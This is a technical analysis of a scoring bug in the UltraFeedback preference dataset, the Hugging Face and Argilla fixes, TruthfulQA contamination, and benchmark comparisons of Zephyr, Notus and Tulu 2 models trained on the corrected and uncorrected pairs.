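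Judges can also notice different things when they rank answers than when they rate each one separately. In an example from Bansal and colleagues, people who ranked two answers preferred the denser one and called the other dull, while people who rated them separately marked the dense answer down for its density and for not following the instructions. Such reversals were more common when the two answers were close in quality.

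The difference also appeared in their tests of models. They trained one reward model on ratings and one on rankings, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers from Alpaca-7B. People then compared the selected answers with those of an older OpenAI model. Randomly picked Alpaca answers won 33.9% of the time, compared with 39.2% for the ratings model's picks and 45.1% for the rankings model's. When people instead scored answers one by one, the ratings model led slightly, gaining 5 points against about 4 for the rankings model. A model can thus do better on a benchmark that uses the same kind of judgment it was trained on.

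This evidence only partly applies to UltraFeedback. Bansal and colleagues changed how many answers the judge saw, but they also switched from scores to a direct choice, while UltraFeedback contains scores in both cases.

### Different weights on the four qualities

The mean aspect rating gives each of the four qualities a weight of exactly one quarter. When GPT-4 gave an overall score, it could weigh them as it liked, and differently for each prompt. Suppose that two answers have these ratings:

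| Answer | Instruction-following | Truthfulness | Honesty | Helpfulness | Equal weights | Weights of 0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4.25 | 4.7 |
| Y | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.5 | 4.2 |

Y has the higher plain average, but a judge who cares mainly about whether the answer does what the user asked would prefer X, and neither result involves an error.

Giving every aspect equal weight is also a choice. Truthfulness and honesty overlap, and together they make up half of the mean aspect rating. An answer that avoids the question can score well on both because it makes few claims that could be false. Few users would give them half the weight on a creative writing task, while users asking a medical question might want to give them more.

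Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, directly estimated how much weight people give to different kinds of error. They asked one group of crowdworkers to mark ten kinds of error in 900 model outputs, made up of news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. A different group rated the same outputs from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. The researchers then fitted a regression to estimate how far the overall score falls when each kind of error is present.

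Refusing to answer lowered the score most, while factual errors and misstatements of the source material had much smaller effects. Hosking and colleagues suggest that people rely on what is easy to see, since checking a fact takes more work than spotting a refusal. Measurement may also explain part of the gap. Annotators agreed less about factual errors than about refusals (0.64 against 0.94, where 1 is full agreement), and a regression tends to underestimate the effect of errors that annotators mark unreliably. Four kinds of error, including harmful content, had no measurable effect, but each occurred in fewer than 1% of the outputs.

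In a follow-up experiment with 1,500 outputs, Hosking and colleagues told models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously. Ratings of assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality, and crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive answers than the researchers did when checking a sample.

That result suggests a possible source of disagreement between ratings in UltraFeedback, where Cui and colleagues told some models to admit uncertainty. A cautious answer could get a high honesty rating but a lower overall score than a confident one. The experiment did not test whether GPT-4 shares this human preference for confidence.

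Ratings of different aspects are not fully independent either. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues included answers that belonged to a different prompt. Crowdworkers correctly marked these as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them, although neither depends on the prompt. A bad first impression apparently affected their other judgments. If the same effect occurs in GPT-4's ratings, its aspect ratings partly repeat its overall assessment of an answer. That would bring the two scores closer together, and different weights would explain less of the 50%.

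More recent work on UltraFeedback shows how much the choice of values matters. *Helpful or Safe?* describes a test of three independent scorers on 500 binarized pairs. Two general-purpose reward models scored the chosen answer higher in 73.0% and 74.6% of pairs, but a scorer trained to judge safety did so in only 45.2%, slightly below chance. With 500 pairs, the difference from 50% is only just statistically significant, so the safer reading is that the labels carry almost no information about safety, which was not one of the four qualities GPT-4 rated. Even the two general-purpose models disagreed with about a quarter of the labels, many times the share that the bug could have affected.

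### Measuring each cause

To measure how much each cause contributes to the 50%, researchers could first correct the false 10s and recount the changed choices, which should lower the figure by about three percentage points at most. They could then count a tie for first place as agreement whenever the other score picks one of the tied answers, which would remove the effect of arbitrary tie-breaking.

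Separating the effect of scoring each answer alone from the effect of weighting the aspects differently would require new ratings. GPT-4 would have to give overall scores to all four answers in one request, so that only the question differed from the aspect ratings. Argilla later added this option to distilabel as "overall-rating". If the new scores picked the same answers as the mean aspect ratings much more often than the original overall scores did, scoring each answer alone would be the main cause of the disagreement. If they didn't, the different weights would be the more likely explanation.

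## Repairing the overall scores or replacing them

The UltraFeedback team dealt with the false 10s by repairing the overall scores, while Argilla stopped using those scores to pick pairs and used the mean aspect rating instead. Both fixes keep most of the bad answers from being marked as chosen, but they produce different training data. Copies of the faulty version also remained in use.

### Repairing the false 10s

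Where dvsrepo had planned to find the false 10s through the tone of the critiques, the UltraFeedback team relied mainly on the aspect ratings. For answers with a suspect 10, it looked at the "fine-grained" score, which Cui and colleagues define as the average of the aspect ratings, and applied this rule:

| Mean aspect rating | New overall score |
|---|---|
| 2 or less | 1 |
| Above 2, up to 4 | A new score based on the existing critique |
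| Above 4 | 10, unchanged |

If GPT-4 rated an answer 2 or lower on average, an overall score of 10 is very unlikely to be right and is probably a 1 that the bug changed. If the average is above 4, the 10 may well be correct. For averages in between, the ratings weren't enough to tell, so the team went back to GPT-4's written comments on the answer.

To average more than 4, an answer needs at least 17 of the 20 possible points. Three 5s and a 1 add up to only 16, so a 1 for any quality is enough to send the answer back to its critique. An average of 2 or less means at most 8 points, which an answer with one 5 can have only if its other three ratings are 1s. An answer with two 5s has at least 12 points and an average of 3, so the rule can't automatically reduce its overall score to 1.

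The middle group matters for cases like the blank reply to the Wells Fargo prompt, whose ratings could have a mean of 3. The ratings alone would not correct its overall score, but a judge should score it low after reading in the critique that there was no output.

The repair can still go wrong in two ways. If GPT-4 wrote a 1 but rated the same answer above 4 on average, the false 10 stays. If it wrote a 10 but rated the answer 2 or less, the repair replaces a correctly recorded score and hides a real disagreement between GPT-4's two ways of scoring. Both cases should be rare because GPT-4 would have to judge the same answer in nearly opposite ways. Checking the number at the end of GPT-4's original reply would avoid both errors, but the rule doesn't require this.

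The rule also covers only scores of 10. It leaves the 8.0s and 7.5s that dvsrepo suspected unchanged, so any that were given to bad answers are still wrong.

For DPO, a bad answer's new score doesn't have to be exactly 1, as long as it is lower than the scores of better answers. The exact number matters more for the reward models of Cui and colleagues, because they depend on the size of the gap between scores. An answer scored 8 is 7 points ahead of one scored 1, but only 4 points ahead of one scored 4.

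Correcting the four-answer dataset also doesn't change the pairs that other people have already made from it. Developers have to run the binarization again. Zephyr's rule picks each rejected answer at random from the other three, so unless the program repeats the old draw, about two thirds of the rejected answers will change even where the chosen answer stays the same. Someone comparing models trained before and after the repair should therefore keep the old draws wherever possible, so that the effect of about 2,000 corrected scores isn't mixed with that of tens of thousands of new rejected answers.

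### Replacing the overall score

Argilla's remedy was quicker. It used the answer with the highest mean aspect rating as the preferred one and picked the rejected one at random from those with a lower mean. This required no new judgments from GPT-4 and no list of the faulty records. In its model card, Argilla described the change as a temporary solution "while we fix the original dataset" and did not say which score would work better once the overall scores were corrected.

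Cui and colleagues recommend that future projects rate each quality separately and score several answers at once, which supports using the mean aspect rating rather than the overall score.

Replacing the overall score, however, changes the chosen answer for many more prompts than fixing the bug would. Correcting the false 10s can change the chosen answer only where the top overall score is 9 or more, apparently 16% of prompts, and if the estimate of 2,000 false 10s is right, the share is about 3%. Argilla's rule changed the chosen answer for about half of all prompts. A developer who adopts it gets rid of the false 10s but also accepts a different view of what makes an answer good.

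### The two remedies on one prompt

In the earlier example with four answers, A had a mean aspect rating of 4.75 and an overall score of 8.5. D, the worst answer, had a mean of 1.25 but an incorrect overall score of 10. B and C were between A and D on both measures.

D's mean is below 2, so the repair changes its overall score to 1. Zephyr's rule then chooses A for its overall score of 8.5, and Argilla's rule also chooses A because it has the highest mean, 4.75. Both rules reject B, C or D at random, so the possible pairs are the same. For a prompt like this, where GPT-4's two procedures agree and only the recorded score is wrong, a developer can use either remedy.

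The results differ when two answers tie for the highest mean. Here is a second invented prompt:

| Answer | Mean aspect rating | Overall score before the repair | Overall score after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 4.5 | 7 | 7 |
| F | 4.5 | 8 | 8 |
| G | 3.0 | 5 | 5 |
| H | 1.5 | 10 | 1 |

With the repaired scores, Zephyr's rule selects F, and the possible pairs are F over E, F over G and F over H. Under Argilla's rule, E and F tie for first place. If the program takes the one listed first, it selects E, and the possible pairs are E over G and E over H, because only G and H have a lower mean. The two remedies then have no pair in common for this prompt, although both handle the false 10 correctly.

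Only the repaired scores can produce a pair that prefers F to E, because Argilla's rule needs a difference in the mean to reject an answer. Whether losing this pair matters depends on how meaningful a one-point difference in the overall score is. GPT-4 scored E and F in separate requests, so it could have scored E a little more strictly. The gap could also reflect something about F that four whole-number ratings were too coarse to record.

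### How Argilla handled ties

Argilla's public descriptions don't fully explain how it handled ties. The blog post and the model card give only the criterion for the chosen answer. Argilla's notes on a Hugging Face page listing its curated datasets add that it picked the rejected answer at random, but they don't mention ties.

The Hugging Face page shows 63,600 rows for Argilla's first set, rounded to the nearest hundred or so, while UltraFeedback has 63,967 prompts, so some 300 to 400 prompts are missing. If all four answers to a prompt have the same mean, a rule that requires the rejected answer to have a lower mean than the chosen one has to drop the prompt, whereas a rule that could reject any of the other three answers would keep it. The missing rows fit the stricter rule, although missing ratings or another filter could also account for them. The row count doesn't indicate which answer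 Argilla's program chose when two tied for the highest mean.

Requiring a lower mean matters because ties are common. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a study of datasets for preference training, notes that GPT-4 often gave the chosen and rejected answers in UltraFeedback identical scores. The number of pairs that Cui and colleagues left out of their reward-model training suggests that about 11% of all possible pairs have equal means. If ties are as common at the top of the ranking as elsewhere, a program that could reject any of the other three answers would produce about 7,300 pairs with equal means, more than three times the estimated number of false 10s. In the second example, such a program could produce E over F, the reverse of a pair from the repaired scores.

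Argilla later treated equal ratings as a separate case in a different dataset, a collection of answer pairs called Orca. Argilla's *Clean an existing preference dataset* marks such pairs as ties, so developers can leave them out. This is a sensible way to handle equal ratings, but it isn't evidence of what Argilla did with UltraFeedback.

Developers can also filter the finished pairs. *MAPES* discards a pair unless the chosen answer is rated higher than the rejected one on at least one of the four qualities. A pair made by Argilla's rule always passes this test, because a higher mean requires at least one higher rating, but a pair picked by overall score can fail it even when the overall scores are correct.

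### What each remedy depends on

| | Repaired overall score | Mean aspect rating |
|---|---|---|
| What it keeps | GPT-4's judgment of the answer as a whole, on a scale of 1 to 10 | Four judgments made against a written standard |
| What it leaves out | The aspect ratings, except to check the 10s | The overall score |
| Main assumption | The aspect ratings can identify a false 10 | The four qualities deserve equal weight |
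| Remaining weakness | GPT-4 scored each answer alone, so its strictness could vary | Many answers have equal means |

Both remedies depend on the aspect ratings, but Argilla's rule depends on them more. The repair uses them as evidence about a small group of answers, and they decide a case without the critique only when they are near either end of the scale, so a half-point error would seldom matter. Under Argilla's rule the ratings decide every pair, and an error of a quarter-point in their average can change the ranking. For example, if GPT-4's four ratings for two answers should add up to 18 and 17 points, a single rating that is one point too low for the first answer makes them tie.

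Even so, the mean isn't necessarily the worse criterion, because the overall score has random errors too, probably larger ones. The repair brings the overall scores closer to what GPT-4 wrote, but it doesn't reduce those errors. Someone who wants to reproduce Zephyr without the bug should use the repaired field, because it changes only what was broken. For a new model, that reason doesn't apply, and the choice depends on how well each score works in training.

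### Argilla's three releases

Argilla published its pairs in three versions, each built on the one before:

1. The first, *ultrafeedback-binarized-preferences*, has one pair per prompt, picked by mean aspect rating. Argilla used it to train Notus.
2. The second has the same name with "cleaned" at the end. Argilla removed the prompts that came from TruthfulQA.
3. The third keeps every rejected answer for each chosen one, instead of a random one. Argilla describes it as an enlarged dataset for experiments with DPO.

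"Cleaned" in the second name refers to the prompts. In the first release, Argilla had already dealt with the false 10s by leaving the overall score out of the choice. The notes on the three sets don't mention a repaired overall score.

Including TruthfulQA in UltraFeedback was a problem because developers use its 817 questions to test how often a model repeats falsehoods. Models trained on UltraFeedback had already seen those questions, along with answers marked as better and worse. A high score could therefore mean that a model remembered the answers, not that it was generally truthful. A low score could also be misleading, because a flipped pair would have trained the model toward the worse answer to a test question.

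Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI noticed the overlap. In *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023), their paper on the Tulu 2 models, Ivison, Wang and colleagues left TruthfulQA out of every comparison that involved a model trained on UltraFeedback. Argilla learned of the problem only after training Notus. It then warned that the TruthfulQA results for both Notus and Zephyr were probably inaccurate, and promised to remove the prompts from future releases. Removing them makes the test usable again only for new models, so it still has to be omitted for existing ones.

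Cui and colleagues included the TruthfulQA questions deliberately. They wanted prompts that test truthfulness, and TruthfulQA has reference answers, which make it easier to judge whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Their check for overlap looked for matching sequences of 13 words or word pieces and covered only three other tests. They advised users to check the rest themselves. Users who do so should also compare whole questions, since a ten-word question is too short to contain a matching sequence of 13 words.

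Removing the TruthfulQA questions takes out only about 1.3% of the prompts. The false 10s from the scoring bug have to be corrected separately, so a dataset can have one fix without the other.

The third release includes up to three pairs per prompt, where the earlier releases have just one, chosen at random. For the first example, it includes A over B, A over C and A over D, so developers don't lose any rejected answers to chance. The set can be almost three times as large, but it still omits comparisons among the other answers, such as B over C. The extra pairs are also not independent evidence. If the mean aspect rating puts the worst answer first, all three pairs are flipped. The expected share of flipped pairs is the same as with one random draw, but the errors come in groups of three.

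### Checking a copy for the bug

Anyone who has the four-answer version with both kinds of score can test whether it predates the repair:

1. Convert the scores to numbers, in case the file stores them as text.
2. Average the four aspect ratings of every answer. Set answers with missing ratings aside, because counting a missing rating as zero would lower the average and cause false alarms.
3. Count the answers with an overall score of 10 and a mean aspect rating of 2 or less.

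The count of 10s with a mean of 2 or below should be zero in a repaired copy, because the UltraFeedback team changed every such score to 1. A count above zero suggests that the copy, or its source, is uncorrected. The count leaves out false 10s with a mean above 2, so it is not an estimate of all false 10s.

A count of zero is weaker evidence, because someone may have filtered out the worst answers without correcting the other scores, or the file may have too few prompts to include a false 10. The test also can't detect errors that the repair left behind.

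Files that contain only pairs need an extra step, since they may lack some of the scores. The user can match each prompt and answer to the four-answer version and look up both scores there. If a chosen answer has a repaired overall score of 1 and another answer to the same prompt has a higher one, whoever made the pair probably used the old scores. Several other signs help to identify a set of pairs:

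| Sign | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The chosen answer has a lower mean aspect rating than the rejected one | Argilla's rule did not produce the pair |
| The same chosen answer appears in up to three pairs | Argilla's third release, or a set built the same way |
| The prompts include TruthfulQA questions | Nobody has removed the test from this copy |

### Papers that leave the version unclear

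Readers of a paper usually can't run these checks, because they have only its description of the data. From "UltraFeedback binarized," they can tell that someone turned the scored answers into pairs, but not which score was used or, if it was the overall score, whether the pairs came from the scores before or after the repair.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) says it uses UltraFeedback Binarized, with the "highest-scoring response" as the chosen one. Liu and colleagues similarly choose the output with the highest GPT-4 score. Both descriptions are ambiguous, because GPT-4 gave each answer four aspect scores and an overall score. The first paper mentions scoring across several dimensions, which suggests it used the aspect scores. Liu and colleagues follow Zephyr, which suggests they used the overall score.

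*Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) is more precise. It gives the full name of Hugging Face's dataset, *HuggingFaceH4/ultrafeedback_binarized*, and states that the chosen answer has the highest overall score. This tells readers how the chosen answers were selected but not which version of the dataset was used, since the owner of a dataset can update it without changing its name.

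Other papers separate the versions they use. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) distinguishes the original UltraFeedback, with four answers per prompt, from a two-answer version that the Allen Institute for AI prepared for its later Tulu 3 models. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses one set of pairs based on the overall score and another based on the average of the aspect ratings, with 60,908 pairs in each. It labels the sets "overall" and "fine-grained" after the scores used, but "overall" could refer to either the faulty field or the repaired one.

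The word "cleaned" in a dataset's name doesn't reliably mean that its scores were corrected, either. In *TruthfulQA contamination*, a discussion on Hugging Face, a user called YodelJudo asks whether a model trained on Hugging Face's pairs has the TruthfulQA problem, and suggests two clean replacements, one from the Allen Institute for AI and one from Argilla. Both have "cleaned" in their names, but the user means that they are free of TruthfulQA's test questions.

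Sometimes the labels no longer come from GPT-4. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) describes pairs picked by overall score, but its experiments use new labels from PairRM, a model that compares two answers and picks the better one. Relabeling can correct a flipped pair, but it can't change which answers were selected. In the first example, a false 10 puts D in every possible pair, while A, the best answer, appears in only a third of the draws. PairRM may correctly mark D as the rejected answer, but A is still missing from the training data in the other two thirds.

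Hugging Face records each revision of a dataset under its own identifier. If a paper gives this identifier, the dataset's name, and the score used to build the pairs, readers can download the same files and count the false 10s themselves.

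## Whether the corrected data made better models

Argilla trained its model Notus on pairs picked by mean aspect rating. Notus did slightly better than Zephyr on most tests and slightly worse on a few, but nearly all of the differences could be due to chance. Only about 3% of Zephyr's pairs involved a false 10, so any benefit from fixing them would have been hard to detect.

### How much difference to expect

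Suppose that, with correct scores, one kind of answer beats another in a share $p$ of pairs, and that random errors flip a share $\varepsilon$ of all pairs. The share of labels that favour the better kind is then

$$q = p(1-\varepsilon) + (1-p)\,\varepsilon = p - \varepsilon(2p-1).$$

If the true preference is 90% and errors flip 3% of the pairs, the preference in the labels is 87.6%. For pairs of this kind, the DPO loss is smallest when the margin $m$ equals the log-odds of the labeled preference $q$, which is $\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$. The errors lower this target from 2.20 to 1.96, so a model that learned it exactly would still have the right preference, but about 11% weaker.

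| True preference | Preference in the labels | Log-odds without errors | Log-odds with 3% flipped | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 59.4% | 0.41 | 0.38 | 6% |
| 75% | 73.5% | 1.10 | 1.02 | 7% |
| 90% | 87.6% | 2.20 | 1.96 | 11% |
| 99% | 96.1% | 4.60 | 3.19 | 30% |

Random errors weaken the clearest preferences most, but they can't reverse a preference unless they flip more than half of the pairs.

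AlpacaEval results give a rough idea of the scale. In this test, GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 questions with those of an older OpenAI model. Tunstall and colleagues report that their model won 85.65% of these comparisons after supervised fine-tuning and 90.60% after DPO, a gain of about 5 points. If flipped pairs had removed 11% of the possible gain, clean pairs would have added another 0.6 points. Win rates aren't proportional to log-odds, so this is only a guess at the order of magnitude.

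The calculation also assumes that the model averages over many similar pairs. But Zephyr learned to rank all its training pairs as labelled, so it had memorised at least some of them individually. Tunstall and colleagues were surprised that this did no harm on the chat tests, where their best model had trained on the pairs for three epochs. A model can apparently memorise a wrong label without applying it to new prompts.

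### Why these errors were worse than random ones

The false 10s all went to the worst answers, including blank replies and replies that ignored the task. These answers were then marked as chosen, so a model could learn that such replies are good. Random errors would largely have cancelled out, because they would have favoured bad answers in some pairs and good ones in others.

The overall rate of 3% also hides a much higher rate among the pairs that contain one of these very bad answers. Suppose that the bug gave a 10 to a share $f$ of the answers that GPT-4 had scored 1, and that no prompt has more than one of them. An answer with a false 10 is always the chosen one. An answer that kept its 1 appears in only a third of the draws, as the rejected one. Among the pairs that contain such an answer, the share that mark it as chosen is therefore

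$$\frac{f}{f + (1-f)/3} = \frac{3f}{1+2f}.$$

At $f = 0.1$, this is 25%. At $f = 0.25$ it reaches 50%, and above that the worst answers win more often than they lose. If the bug turned every 1 into a 10, as the simple multiplication rule would have done, answers that deserved a 1 lost in almost none of Zephyr's pairs. Answers that deserved a 2 or a 3 still lost in many correctly labelled pairs, and the model learned from these to avoid most kinds of poor answer.

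The arithmetic of DPO may explain why Zephyr did not start giving blank replies. An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, and the average UltraFeedback answer has 305 tokens. At Zephyr's $\beta$ of 0.1, a margin of 2 requires the change in log-probability during training to differ by 20 between the two answers. If a flipped pair consists of a blank reply and an ordinary answer of average length, the model can reach that margin by making each token of the ordinary answer about 6% less likely, without making the blank reply any more likely.

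Imitation training can't avoid the problem this way, because it uses no rejected answers. In a side experiment, Tunstall and colleagues followed the usual supervised fine-tuning with one more epoch in which the model learned to imitate the top-ranked UltraFeedback answers, which would have included those with false 10s. They reported no impact on performance, but the model's AlpacaEval result fell from 85.65% to 78.54%, a drop of almost four standard errors. The bug may have contributed, but other explanations are at least as likely, since many of the imitated answers came from weaker models and some followed odd instructions, such as ending with a confidence level in percent.

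### Zephyr and Notus compared

Both models started from the same fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B and, according to Argilla, differed only in their preference data. Notus's results on the seven academic tests come from a run on 29 November 2023, two days after dvsrepo described the bug on GitHub.

| Test | What it measures | Zephyr | Notus | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Two-turn conversations, scored from 1 to 10 by GPT-4 | 7.34 | 7.30 | −0.04 |
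| AlpacaEval | Wins against an older model, judged by GPT-4 | 90.60% | 91.42% | +0.82 |
| ARC | School science questions | 62.03 | 64.59 | +2.56 |
| HellaSwag | Picking a sensible continuation | 84.36 | 84.78 | +0.42 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 61.07 | 63.03 | +1.96 |
| TruthfulQA | Resisting common misconceptions | 57.45 | 54.37 | −3.08 |
| Winogrande | Working out what a pronoun refers to | 77.74 | 79.40 | +1.66 |
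| GSM8K | School mathematics problems | 12.74 | 15.16 | +2.42 |
| DROP | Reading passages and calculating from them | 9.66 | 8.91 | −0.75 |
| Average of the seven academic tests | | 52.15 | 52.89 | +0.74 |

Notus leads on AlpacaEval and on five of the seven academic tests. It trails by the most on TruthfulQA, where neither score is reliable because both models trained on the test's questions. Without that test, Notus's lead on the academic average grows from 0.74 to 1.38 points.

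Argilla announced that Notus had surpassed both Zephyr and Claude 2, a much larger commercial model from Anthropic, on AlpacaEval. Claude 2's win rate was 91.36%, and Notus led it by 0.06 percentage points, or about half a question out of 805.

### How much of the gap is noise

A win rate $p$ measured on $n$ questions has a standard error of

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

This gives a standard error of 1.03 points for Zephyr, the same figure Tunstall and colleagues report, and 0.99 for Notus. If the two results are independent, the standard error of their difference is $\sqrt{1.03^2 + 0.99^2} = 1.43$ points. The gap of 0.82 points is therefore about 0.6 standard errors. A 95% interval for the true difference runs from 2.0 points in Zephyr's favour to 3.6 in Notus's. AlpacaEval would need about 19,000 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of this size.

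Both models answered the same questions, so their results are not fully independent. This could make the comparison more precise, since some questions are hard for both. Statistical significance then depends on the questions that one model won and the other lost. Zephyr lost about 76 comparisons and Notus about 69. A difference of seven would be significant only if the models had different outcomes on no more than about ten questions, so they would have to lose on nearly all the same ones. That is unlikely for models trained on such different pairs.

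GPT-4 scores 160 replies on MT-Bench, so the gap of 0.04 amounts to about six points in total. That is small beside the range of roughly 7.0 to 7.3 that Tunstall and colleagues found when they changed only the number of training epochs.

The same method gives gaps between 0.8 and 1.8 standard errors on ARC, HellaSwag, Winogrande and GSM8K. But MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so its gap of almost 2 points is around three standard errors, and the choice of questions probably can't explain it. Small differences in how people run the test also affect scores. Tunstall and colleagues give Zephyr's MMLU score as 61.44, while Argilla lists 61.07. That 0.37-point difference is much smaller than the gap between the models.

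The GSM8K result also calls for some caution because both models failed most of the 1,319 problems. Notus solved 200 and Zephyr solved 168. *ORPO* (2024), a paper on a different method of preference training, reports that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 61,000 UltraFeedback examples also lacked coding and math skills, and suggests that the training data did not cover them enough. If so, a result on school math is weak evidence about the quality of the labels.

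None of these standard errors includes the variation from randomness in training. A second Notus trained on the same pairs in a different order would get somewhat different scores. Measuring this variation would take several runs on each set of pairs, and Argilla reports only one model.

GPT-4 scored the training data and also judged both chat tests. Tunstall and colleagues warn that GPT-4 tends to favour models trained on its output, and to favour long answers even when they may be wrong. Both models learned from GPT-4's scores, so the first bias needn't favour either one, but a higher win rate could come from longer answers as easily as from better ones.

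### What changed along with the bug

Even a clear win for Notus would not have shown that the bug had harmed Zephyr, because Argilla's method changed several things at once:

- The false 10s no longer determined any chosen answer.
- The chosen answer was now the one with the highest mean aspect rating, a different criterion from the overall score.
- The chosen answer changed for about half of the prompts, most of which had no false 10.
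- Argilla drew the rejected answers afresh, so where the chosen answer stayed the same, only about a third of the rejected ones did.

If the draws were independent, only about one pair in six was the same in both training sets, so the comparison is between largely different pairs drawn from the same pool of answers.

These changes could also have offset each other. If removing the false 10s raised the model's score by one point and the new criterion lowered it by one point, Notus would have scored the same as Zephyr. A small gap between the two models therefore does not prove that the bug was harmless.

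The H4 team's additional experiment doesn't settle the question either. Argilla describes it as a validation of the new way of picking pairs but gives no scores or details of the set-up. Such an experiment could show that pairs picked by mean aspect rating produce a good model, but the team would also have to train a model on repaired overall scores to separate the effect of the bug from that of the new selection criterion.

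Argilla called the choice between the two scores, once the data was fixed, "a very interesting open question", and planned to run the comparison in the following weeks. The choice also affects costs, because rating four aspects takes four requests per prompt, or about 256,000 for the whole dataset, while one overall rating of all four answers together would take about 64,000. Argilla later used a single overall rating in a small demonstration of distilabel, to send fewer requests to OpenAI.

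### Reward models trained on each score

Cui and colleagues' experiment with reward models comes closer to answering Argilla's question, because the two main models differed only in which UltraFeedback score they learned from. A third model learned from mean aspect ratings without outside data. The table shows how often each model predicted which of two answers people preferred.

| Test | Mean aspect ratings and outside data | Overall scores and outside data | Mean aspect ratings only |
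|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful (assistant dialogues) | 71.0% | 71.0% | 66.7% |
| OpenAI WebGPT (answers to questions) | 65.2% | 62.0% | 65.1% |
| OpenAI Summarization | 74.0% | 73.0% | 66.8% |
| Stanford SHP (posts from online forums) | 73.7% | 73.6% | 68.4% |
| Average | 71.0% | 69.9% | 66.8% |

The average understates the difference between the scores. UltraFeedback supplied 340,025 of the 749,702 training pairs, or 45%. The rest came from the same three sources as the Anthropic, Summarization and SHP tests, so both models were trained directly for those tests, apart from anything they learned from UltraFeedback. Neither was trained on WebGPT data. The third model scored 65.1% on the WebGPT test, which suggests that the outside data made almost no difference on that test and that the 3.2-point gap comes from the UltraFeedback scores.

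That gap is hard to explain by chance in the choice of test questions. If Cui and colleagues used all 19,578 comparisons in the WebGPT set, the standard error of the difference is about 0.5 points, and the gap is more than six times as large. But they report only one training run for each model, so some of the gap could still come from randomness in training.

The overall-score model almost certainly learned from the faulty scores. Cui and colleagues included it in the first version of their paper, in October 2023, before Argilla found the bug. The later version repeats the accuracy figures, so it does not report a new model trained on corrected scores. The bug could have left the model unaffected only if the error arose while the team was preparing the data for release, after it had trained the model.

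That makes the bug a possible cause of the 3.2-point difference, but probably not the main one. If each of 2,000 false 10s flipped three pairs, the 6,000 flipped pairs made up 0.8% of the model's training data, and random errors at that rate would normally reduce accuracy by far less. These errors were not random and could have taught the model to prefer blank replies, but that should seldom matter on WebGPT, where answers average 188 tokens and few are likely to be blank.

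Cui and colleagues offer two explanations, more precise ratings and a consistent standard across the four answers, and both fit this test better. Many WebGPT pairs contain two reasonable answers, and a judge whose strictness varies between requests is most likely to misorder answers of similar quality. Such variation would affect many more UltraFeedback pairs than the bug did.

### A controlled comparison on Tulu 2

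In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison and colleagues compared the two scores by training two copies of Tulu 2 13B, a fine-tuned version of Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. They trained each copy with DPO for three epochs on 60,908 pairs, picked by overall score for one copy and by mean aspect rating for the other. They used Zephyr's settings, except that $\beta$ was 0.01 instead of 0.1, which lets training change the model more.

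The researchers took the data from Argilla's cleaned release, without the TruthfulQA prompts, and tested the models on 11 benchmarks in six categories:

| Category | Before DPO | Overall score | Mean aspect rating | Difference between the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 55.4 | 55.6 | 55.3 | −0.3 |
| Reasoning | 47.8 | 48.8 | 50.9 | +2.1 |
| Coding | 45.1 | 46.5 | 45.9 | −0.6 |
| Truthfulness | 56.6 | 67.6 | 69.3 | +1.7 |
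| Safety | 91.8 | 92.1 | 91.9 | −0.2 |
| Instruction following | 44.2 | 51.1 | 52.8 | +1.7 |
| Average | 56.8 | 60.3 | 61.0 | +0.7 |

Training on the mean aspect rating produced a better model on average than training on the overall score, with sizeable leads in three categories and small deficits in the other three. But most of the gain from DPO was also there with the overall score, which added 3.5 points compared with 4.2 for the mean aspect rating. UltraFeedback ranked first among the study's 14 preference datasets with either score, as none of the others produced an average above 59.2.

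Ivison and colleagues conclude that rating aspects separately and averaging the scores tends to work better than asking for one overall judgment. Their own results suggest that a lead of 0.7 points is uncertain. They report two different averages, 62.2 and 61.7, for a model trained on UltraFeedback with PPO, a reinforcement-learning method, although they describe the set-up as the same. If these are two separate runs, repeating an experiment on the same data can change the average by half a point.

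These results only partly match the differences between Zephyr and Notus. Choosing pairs by mean aspect rating gave better reasoning results in Ivison and colleagues' comparison, which used GSM8K as one of its two reasoning tests, and Notus also beat Zephyr on GSM8K. On MMLU, their factuality test, Notus clearly beat Zephyr, but the model trained on pairs chosen by mean aspect rating trailed by 0.3 points in their comparison. Choosing pairs this way therefore doesn't reliably improve MMLU results, and the gap between Zephyr and Notus may have come from something particular to those two runs. Notus trailed Zephyr on truthfulness, but the mean aspect rating gave a lead of 1.7 points in Ivison and colleagues' comparison, where the training data didn't include the test's questions.

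The paper does not specify whether the overall scores in Argilla's release had been repaired, so the bug's effect on the comparison is unclear. If they had been, the false 10s had little effect on the result, and the 0.7-point difference directly, though uncertainly, answers Argilla's open question in favour of the mean aspect rating. If they had not, the difference combines the effects of the bug and the criterion, as the comparison of Zephyr and Notus does. In that case, the bug could have lowered performance by more than 0.7 points only if the mean aspect rating was otherwise the worse criterion.

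Ivison and colleagues also trained models on parts of UltraFeedback, and two of their results bear on how much a few thousand wrong labels could matter. In one experiment, they trained on 10,000 pairs of answers from only the strongest, the middling or the weakest of the 17 models. The resulting average scores were 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5. Better answers did not produce a better model, so the researchers concluded that the quality of the answers matters less than GPT-4's decision about which answer is better, which is what the bug corrupted.

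In the other experiment, they trained only on the 2,339 pairs with FalseQA prompts, which are questions with false premises. This raised the average from 56.8 to 57.8. So a set of pairs about as large as the estimated number of false 10s can have a visible effect when a model trains on nothing else. Zephyr's training data had about 30 other pairs for every flipped one, and many of them trained the model toward the opposite preference.

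### An experiment to isolate the bug

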